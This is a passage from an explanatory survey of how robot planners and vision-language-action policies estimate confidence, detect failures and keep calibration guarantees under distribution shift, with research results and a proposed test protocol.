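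Agents don't reliably find the right explanation even when they know the physical laws may be unusual. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models run experiments in 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces. The strongest models passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed where the cause was hidden, such as an invisible particle. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't give the best explanations. The paper also cites an analysis of scientific agents' reasoning, in which they ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

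### Hypotheses from the task

Another way to find a missing mechanism is to ask what would have to be true for the task to be possible. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* with a system called HUME. The system starts with a list of known places and objects, and rules for what each action requires and changes. If someone asks for a heated chicken burger, HUME may find no burger on its list and no action that heats food. A language model then proposes hypotheses to fill these gaps, for example that there is a burger in the fridge, that it is a chicken burger, and that the microwave will heat it.

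HUME marks each hypothesis as true, false or unknown, and the language model proposes the conditions for checking it. For instance, the robot may have to hold the burger to see what kind it is. The planner gives actions that rely on an unchecked hypothesis ten times their normal penalty, so it tends to put the check first. If the check fails, the language model proposes something else and the robot makes a new plan.

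In one demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds without knowing what the increase button did. It guessed that each press added 10 seconds. When the first press added only 5, it corrected the rule and reached 40 seconds. Under its first guess, it would have planned four presses and reached only 20 seconds. One press was enough to learn the rule here, but it would have misled the robot if the button added larger steps at longer times.

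Xiao and colleagues compared planners in a block world containing unlabelled machines, in simulated homes, and on a real robot given five household tasks. Planners that treated hypotheses as uncertain generally did better than those that treated them as facts. The real-robot results reflect only planning, because the team retried failed movements until they worked.

HUME looks only for gaps that the instruction points to. If someone asks for hot soup, it can infer that it needs something that heats soup. But the request doesn't mention sparks, so it gives HUME no basis for proposing that a metal bowl is dangerous. HUME also treats a hypothesis as true if the language model gives no condition for checking it. One worked example in its prompt includes the unchecked assumption that a toaster toasts bread.

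### When the surprise comes too late

A robot that puts a metal bowl in the microwave may get its first prediction error when the sparks start. The Balloons domain has a milder version of this problem, because the robot can't recapture a released balloon, which bursts if it reaches the ceiling. EMPIRIC solved all five runs there. A version without its fitted parameters solved two, and one without explicit handling of uncertainty solved three. All five failures were burst balloons. In one of them, the agent trusted a simulation that left 15 mm of clearance, although earlier boxes had overshot by more than that. EMPIRIC used its past prediction errors to reject a release with too small a margin.

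EMPIRIC could restart a training task after a burst, but a household robot can't undo the damage if it cracks a jar. The robot can sometimes try a smaller version of the action first, although this also makes the prediction error smaller. Lifting a glued block by 1 cm instead of 10 cm produces an error only twice the sensor noise. Averaging eight independent readings would raise that ratio to nearly six. A small test may still miss an effect that appears only above a certain force or temperature.

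### Marking unreliable predictions in advance

A warning before the robot acts would be better. A video world model predicts what a camera will see if the robot makes a given series of movements. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) train such a model to mark the parts of its prediction that are likely to be wrong.

The model generates video in a compressed form, as a grid of numbers. A probe reads the model's internal activity and the planned movements, and estimates the chance that each number is within a set distance of its real value. Training compares the generated video with a real recording. One version minimises the Brier score of these estimates, which is lowest on average when they match the real chances. The software then turns the estimates into a colour map of the video, with doubtful areas in red.

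In one test, the model predicted that a green object would appear from nowhere in the gripper as the robot reached for a pot, which the map marked in red. But the probe's confidence was only weakly related to the size of the error, with a correlation of −0.37 for the best of three versions and −0.17 for the most flexible one, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

Mei and colleagues also made 50 recordings under unfamiliar conditions, ten for each of five changes: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects and an altered gripper. The expected calibration error was about 0.10, and the error in the worst confidence group was 0.17. The probe was therefore fairly well calibrated, but this doesn't show that it can pick out the dangerous part of a scene, since most of the generated video is close to correct.

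The tests also changed appearances much more than physics. The team altered the gripper with towels and soft toys, chosen so they wouldn't noticeably change how the robot moved. Two glued blocks can look just like two loose ones. If the training videos contain no glue, the model will probably predict that the second block stays on the table, and the probe is unlikely to mark that prediction. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee holds only for conditions like those in training.

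Planning with the model can make this problem worse. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a controller steers toward situations in which the model predicts success, so confidence calibrated on ordinary recordings may be unreliable there. The survey recommends that developers recheck the calibration whenever the robot's policy changes and decide in advance what the robot will do when confidence is low, such as predict less far ahead, collect data or stop safely.

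*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina et al., 2026) found that the visual quality of a predicted video doesn't show whether it will lead to a good decision. The paper's method, CURE, checks how well the training data cover the choices the planner is considering, and collects new data where coverage is missing. It reduced the loss from poor decisions by 10–25% compared with the best cautious rule tested. But a check like this could miss the glue as well, because many recordings of loose blocks would look like good coverage for a glued pair. To find the glue, the robot would still have to lift one block and see whether the other moves with it.

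## Confidence in unfamiliar scenes and in low-level robot control

Setting a confidence threshold in one kitchen assumes that the robot will later work in similar conditions. In another kitchen, the same confidence may correspond to a much lower chance of success. Researchers call this difference between calibration and deployment conditions a distribution shift. It affects both the planner and the vision-language-action policy that moves the arm. The policy can't ask questions, so someone has to infer its uncertainty from its movements or internal activity.

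### What can change between two kitchens

| What is new | Example | A physical knowledge gap? | Does the scene look odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Dark counters, a dim lamp | No | Yes |
| Objects | An unfamiliar kind of ladle | Only if its weight, grip or strength matters and is unknown | Usually |
| Dynamics | A familiar mug, now full of coffee | Yes | Often not |
| The robot's body | A gripper with worn pads | Yes, if the agent doesn't know its new limits | Often not |

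A detector of unusual images will flag the dark counters, even though the robot may handle them well. It will probably miss the full mug, which looks normal from the side.

Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, tested how policies respond to unfamiliar weight in LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark of household chores. Xu made containers in 23 tasks heavier without changing their shape, and signalled the change by mentioning the contents in the instruction or showing coffee in the mug. Most of the six policies lifted the heavy objects much as they lifted the light ones, and succeeded less often. One dropped a mug whose mass had increased from 16.5 g to 186.1 g. Three policies did move differently, but in response to the new words or pixels. Unlike people, none lifted heavier objects more slowly.

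LIBERO gives every object the same density, a tenth that of water, so mass depends only on volume. Training there doesn't teach a policy that a full mug weighs more than an empty one. Good confidence scores on standard LIBERO tasks therefore don't show that the scores change with an object's weight.

Policies trained on real robot data also represent weight poorly. Xu trained probes on the activations for objects' names. The probes' accuracy was 41 percentage points above chance for identifying an object's category, but 19 points above chance for comparing two objects' masses.

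Some tasks are nearly impossible without this knowledge. In *PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026), robots threw objects at targets, which requires allowing for mass, centre of mass and friction. Every current policy tested succeeded less than 3% of the time overall. Supplying the true properties substantially improved results in the simplest setting, with uniform objects and one fixed target, so missing knowledge probably caused some of the failures there.

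### Reading confidence from movements

Some robot policies choose movements the way a language model chooses words. OpenVLA, a widely used open policy, describes each movement with seven numbers, six for the motion of the hand and one for the gripper. For each number, it assigns probabilities to 256 possible values and picks the most likely one. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) use the average probability of the seven chosen values as the policy's confidence.

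This average can hide low confidence in one important value. If six values have a probability of 0.95 and the gripper's value has 0.30, the average is still 0.86, although the policy has very low confidence in whether to close its gripper. The probabilities also concern the next movement rather than the success of the whole task. High probabilities and task success tend to occur together because a policy is usually more confident in its movements in familiar situations, but a tester has to check this.

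Other policies, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, generate continuous motion by refining random numbers into a smooth path, so they don't produce probabilities for a list of options. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how familiar the policy's internal activity is.

The method labels every moment in a set of successful demonstrations with a random list of +1s and −1s, then trains a small network to predict these labels from the policy's activity and the robot's state. If a situation occurs only once, the network can memorise its label. If it occurs n times with different random labels, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. The average squared size of each number in that prediction is 1/n, so a situation seen once scores about 1 and one seen 100 times scores about 0.01. A curve fitted to known successes and failures converts the score into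 a chance of success.

This works for both types of policy, but it has the same weakness as the image detector. Before the robot lifts the full mug, the image, the instruction and the position of the arm may all match the demonstrations, so the score may stay low.

### Calibration over the course of a task

Zollo and Zemel tested four token-based policies on LIBERO, with 500 trials for each group of ten tasks. The policies had trained on similar tasks, so the study doesn't cover distribution shift.

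Zollo and Zemel followed OpenVLA's confidence through whole runs. In all six settings, calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The improvement may come from the robot getting a better view of an object as it approaches. The later decline shows a limit of the measure, since a policy can assign high confidence to its next movement even after knocking over a bottle. They could locate the halfway point only after a run ended, because a robot can't detect it during the run.

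They then tried two ways to improve the confidence estimate made before the first movement. In one, a language model reworded each instruction 20 times, and they averaged the policy's confidence over the 20 versions while the robot followed the original. This lowered expected calibration error in five of six settings, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. Averaging removes noise caused by the choice of words, but all 20 versions describe the same mug, so it can't correct a false assumption about the mug's weight.

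The other method recalibrates each of the seven numbers separately:

confidence = (1/7) Σ σ(aᵢpᵢ + bᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the chosen value for number i, aᵢ and bᵢ come from labelled runs, and σ again keeps each term between 0 and 1. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two among the seven numbers, possibly because demonstrations contain many gripper movements and few large wrist turns. Recalibrating each number separately cut the overall error by up to almost 20% compared with using one correction for the average.

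### Brief critical moments

Averaging over time can hide high uncertainty, just as averaging over the seven numbers can. Suppose a policy's uncertainty is 0.2 for most of a 200-step run but jumps to 2.0 for ten steps as it misses its grasp. The average is 0.29, so a successful run with a steady uncertainty of 0.3 would look slightly riskier.

In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore average over a short sliding window and keep the highest average. With a 50-step window, the failed run above scores 0.56 and the successful one 0.3. They also change the weight of moments when the arm reverses direction, and learn a weight for each of the seven numbers. The gripper received the maximum weight in all four groups of LIBERO tasks.

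| AUROC for failed runs (OpenVLA) | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 (long tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the run | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Full method, tuned on the same group | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |
| Full method, tuned on the Spatial group | 0.780 | 0.819 | 0.715 |

The last row tests a modest shift, to other tasks in the same simulator, and most of the improvement remains. Part of the improvement may come from run length, though, because failed runs tend to last longer, as in the simulated household, and so have more windows from which to take a maximum. A comparison with step count alone would show how much this matters.

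Another approach is to retrain the policy so that its confidence reflects success. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) pairs moments at similar points in successful and failed runs of the same task. Training penalizes the policy unless its confidence in the successful run, c₊, exceeds its confidence in the failed run, c₋, by at least 0.2. The penalty is max(0, 0.2 − c₊ + c₋)².

On 100 held-out LIBERO-10 starting positions, retraining raised the AUROC for failure from 0.4485 to 0.7327, using the same confidence measure before and after. But average task success fell from 58% to 55%. The drop could be chance, but retraining could also have caused it, because changing the probabilities can change which movement the policy picks. A linear probe on the original policy reached an AUROC of 0.6436 and can't affect the policy's movements. It isn't clear that retraining beats the probe, because the 95% interval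 for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20. Godwin didn't test a distribution shift, so the probe seems the safer choice for now.

### Do the monitors survive a shift?

On standard LIBERO tasks with π0.5, the VLAConf score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.731 for a linear classifier on the same internal features. Huang and colleagues measured this halfway through each run, defining halfway in a successful run as half the time to success. That point probably comes earlier than the halfway point of a failed run, so the step number, which VLAConf receives, may partly reveal the outcome. For OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, removing the step number raised the Brier score (lower is better) only slightly before the first movement, from 0.161 to 0.169, but much more at the halfway point, from 0.107 to 0.166. A leak would cause this pattern, although knowing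 the stage of the task could also help legitimately.

Results from before the robot's first movement avoid this problem, but they are much weaker under distribution shift. Huang and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the layout, camera, lighting, background, wording, sensor noise or the robot's starting position. After they recalibrated VLAConf with new labelled runs for each test suite, its average Brier score was 0.173. A predictor that always output the average success rate for each kind of change would get the same score, so VLAConf could not identify which individual runs would fail.

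The comparison is similar on a real robot arm. The robot folded a towel in 24 of 48 attempts, and VLAConf's Brier score was 0.271, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get.

VLAConf seemed useful for deciding when to hand over control. In 300 simulated runs, π0.5 succeeded 88.7% of the time alone and 94.7% when an expert policy briefly took over in the 10% of runs that VLAConf rated riskiest. Random handovers in 9% of runs raised success to 89.7%. However, Huang and colleagues selected the runs using their complete recordings, which a robot wouldn't have while working. With handovers in 30% of runs, success fell to 92.0%, and handing over at a fixed time did at least as well.

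*SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on a policy's internal features from successful and failed runs. The detector raises an alarm when its risk score exceeds the average for successful runs at the same step by a margin set by conformal prediction. It was tested on tasks it had not been trained on, using OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST in simulation and on real robots, and gave the best trade-off between accuracy and detection time among the methods compared.

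In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested this detector under stronger shifts. Their real-robot tests included new objects and tasks, clutter, changed lighting and different starting positions. They also trained and calibrated a version of the detector on runs with deliberate changes, such as distracting objects and reworded instructions. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine alarm settings. F1 combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

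| F1 for detecting failures | Always raise an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

Varied training helped in every setting. But with π0 on the real robot, both detectors scored below a baseline that always raises an alarm, because most attempts failed. None of the deliberate changes targeted weight or friction.

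In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to decide when a robot should ask for help, using the uncertainty of each action token. They ran π0-FAST on a real arm in a toy kitchen, where it lifted vegetables and moved a pot. They labelled every step at which the robot was making no progress as one that needed help. The network was trained on 160 runs in familiar arrangements and tested on 469 runs with new positions and unseen objects. The baseline was a conformal threshold on average uncertainty, set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

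| | Familiar: steps needing help that it caught | Familiar: accuracy | Shifted: steps needing help that it caught | Shifted: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT | 78% | 89% | 43% | 69% |
| Conformal threshold | 82% | 48% | 75% | 50% |

INSIGHT made far fewer unnecessary requests for help than the threshold baseline, but after the shift it missed more than half of the steps where the robot needed help. The baseline still detected most of these steps, but only because it asked for help so often that its accuracy was close to chance.

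### What a shift does to guarantees

The conformal threshold in that experiment was meant to miss at most 20% of the steps needing help. It missed 18% in familiar arrangements and 25% after the shift. A version calibrated only on whole-run outcomes missed 24% before the shift and 90% after it.

The earlier list of 19 calibration scores, which gave a cut-off of 0.70, shows why. Suppose a new kitchen makes the planner less sure of the right option, so every score rises by 0.2. The cut-off then covers only the 13 tasks that used to score 0.50 or less, and the robot keeps the right option about 68% of the time instead of the promised 80%.

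Guarantees for failure detectors are often narrower still. The conformal guarantee in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits only false alarms on successful runs in familiar conditions, as the paper notes, so the detector could satisfy it while missing every failure.

**Reweighting** adjusts the weight of old test runs to match the mix of objects in the new kitchen. Suppose a robot fails 2% of the tasks it accepts with light objects and 30% of those with heavy ones. Its selective risk is 3.4% if 5% of the objects are heavy, and 13.2% if 40% are. A tester who knows the new mix can predict this increase by counting each old run with a heavy object 8 times and each run with a light one 0.63 times. But if only 10 of 200 old runs involved heavy objects, the estimate depends mostly on those 10 and is only about as precise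 as one from 56 unweighted runs.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied how much data is needed to guarantee both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage in this way. Guaranteeing the error rate requires labelled examples from the old conditions, and guaranteeing the coverage requires unlabelled examples from the new ones. Halving the distance to the best achievable coverage takes about four times as many of each. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method could give a guarantee in 583 when it was given the correct weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. It refused in the rest, and none of its guarantees was wrong.

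Reweighting also assumes that the same input leads to the same outcome in both places. The full mug violates this assumption because it looks familiar to the robot but leads to a different result. If nothing the robot observes distinguishes heavy mugs from light ones, the tester can't assign weights to the examples.

**Robust margins** allow for the worst shift within a stated limit. If a new kitchen can raise any score by at most 0.2, the tester raises the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.90 and restores the 80%. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.10. When told to clear away "that thing", it would offer the user all five options. If scores could rise by 0.3, it would have to keep every option on every task.

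In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) applied this to a simulated vehicle avoiding two moving obstacles. The vehicle measures how fast the obstacles move sideways, and a model generates artificial prediction errors for those conditions, so the extra margin can stay fairly small. With this margin, the vehicle met its 90% target in all ten test environments, while a fixed margin based on the original conditions led to collisions. The calculation took up to half a second per step, compared with 42 milliseconds for planning alone. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the shift without some prior knowledge, so for the mug, somebody would have to set a limit on how heavy it could be.

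Setting a new threshold with **fresh labels** requires the fewest assumptions. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from fixed lists of options, with a target error rate of 10% on the questions the models answered. With a threshold certified on earlier data, the error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on shifted questions, compared with 9 to 14 for conformal prediction sets. The paper states that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system hasn't seen, so its method certifies a new threshold when labelled data from the new conditions arrive.

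Under their rule, the tester needs 22 accepted tasks without an error, or 38 with one error, to certify an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence. Running that many trials is practical for folding towels, but with boiling water and glass jars, collecting the labels may break several jars. Those labels also apply only while conditions stay the same.

### A test protocol for shift

1. **Calibrate once.** Set the threshold in one kitchen with one robot, and don't adjust it during the tests. Run every task to its end, in a simulator or with a person ready to step in.
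2. **Change one factor at a time.** Repeat the same tasks with a dimmer lamp, then a new mug of the same weight, then the original mug with hidden ballast, then worn gripper pads. Combine changes only after testing each alone, since a new mug that is also heavier won't show which difference mattered.
3. **Vary the clues separately from the physics.** Include a light mug with a "full" label and a heavy one with no label. A policy that changes its grip only when it sees the label is responding to the word.
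4. **Report calibration, ranking, coverage, selective risk and task success for each condition.** With 100 runs per condition, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.
5. **Recalibrate with fresh labels as a separate test,** and state how many it took. Recalibrated results don't show how the robot would have done on its first day.

Suppose the tests give these results.

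| Condition | Success if it attempts every task | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kitchen | 90% | 80% | 5% |
| Dimmer lamp | 88% | 20% | 5% |
| Same mug, hidden ballast | 40% | 80% | 60% |

With the dimmer lamp, the robot now hands over four in five tasks, most of which it could have done, but selective risk alone would not show this harm. Coverage alone would not show the harm from the ballast. With the ballast, the tasks the robot accepts fail as often as tasks in general, so its confidence no longer ranks tasks by how likely they are to succeed.

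### Early warning, or noticing too late

An alarm is an early warning only if someone can still prevent the harm. For each task, the tester should mark the last moment when stopping would help, such as just before a mug leaves the table, and subtract the time a person needs to respond. An alarm after the resulting deadline counts as noticing a failure.

Scores often improve late in a run for reasons that don't help prevent failures. For Godwin's retrained policy, AUROC was 0.70 after 130 steps and 0.78 after 260, but the later figure excludes runs that had already ended, so the two figures cover different sets of runs. Scoring every run at the same early step, as in the simulated household, avoids this problem.

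*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows how well a detector can score on runs already known to have failed. Blocking part of the camera's view cut OpenVLA's success on LIBERO-10 from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, a probe distinguished the steps just before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. The same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera shook instead. The probe also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run when the view was clear. At that rate, a robot doing 20 such chores a day would be interrupted about 66 times.

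Training a probe on the stretch of a run before each failure seems to help it detect failures early. Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026) did this in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their probe improved early detection by up to 30% over the best learned baseline at the same rate of false alarms. On unseen tasks, its limits on missed failures and false alarms held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods. It also predicts the type of failure, which could help a robot choose between loosening its grip and putting the object down.

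If a mug contains hidden ballast, nothing in the scene reveals the extra weight, so no method can fairly be expected to give a warning before contact. The earliest useful evidence comes when the gripper takes the load. A robot that lifts the mug a centimetre, compares the measured force with the force it predicted and sets the mug down again has detected the problem in time, even if its confidence was high when it reached for the handle.
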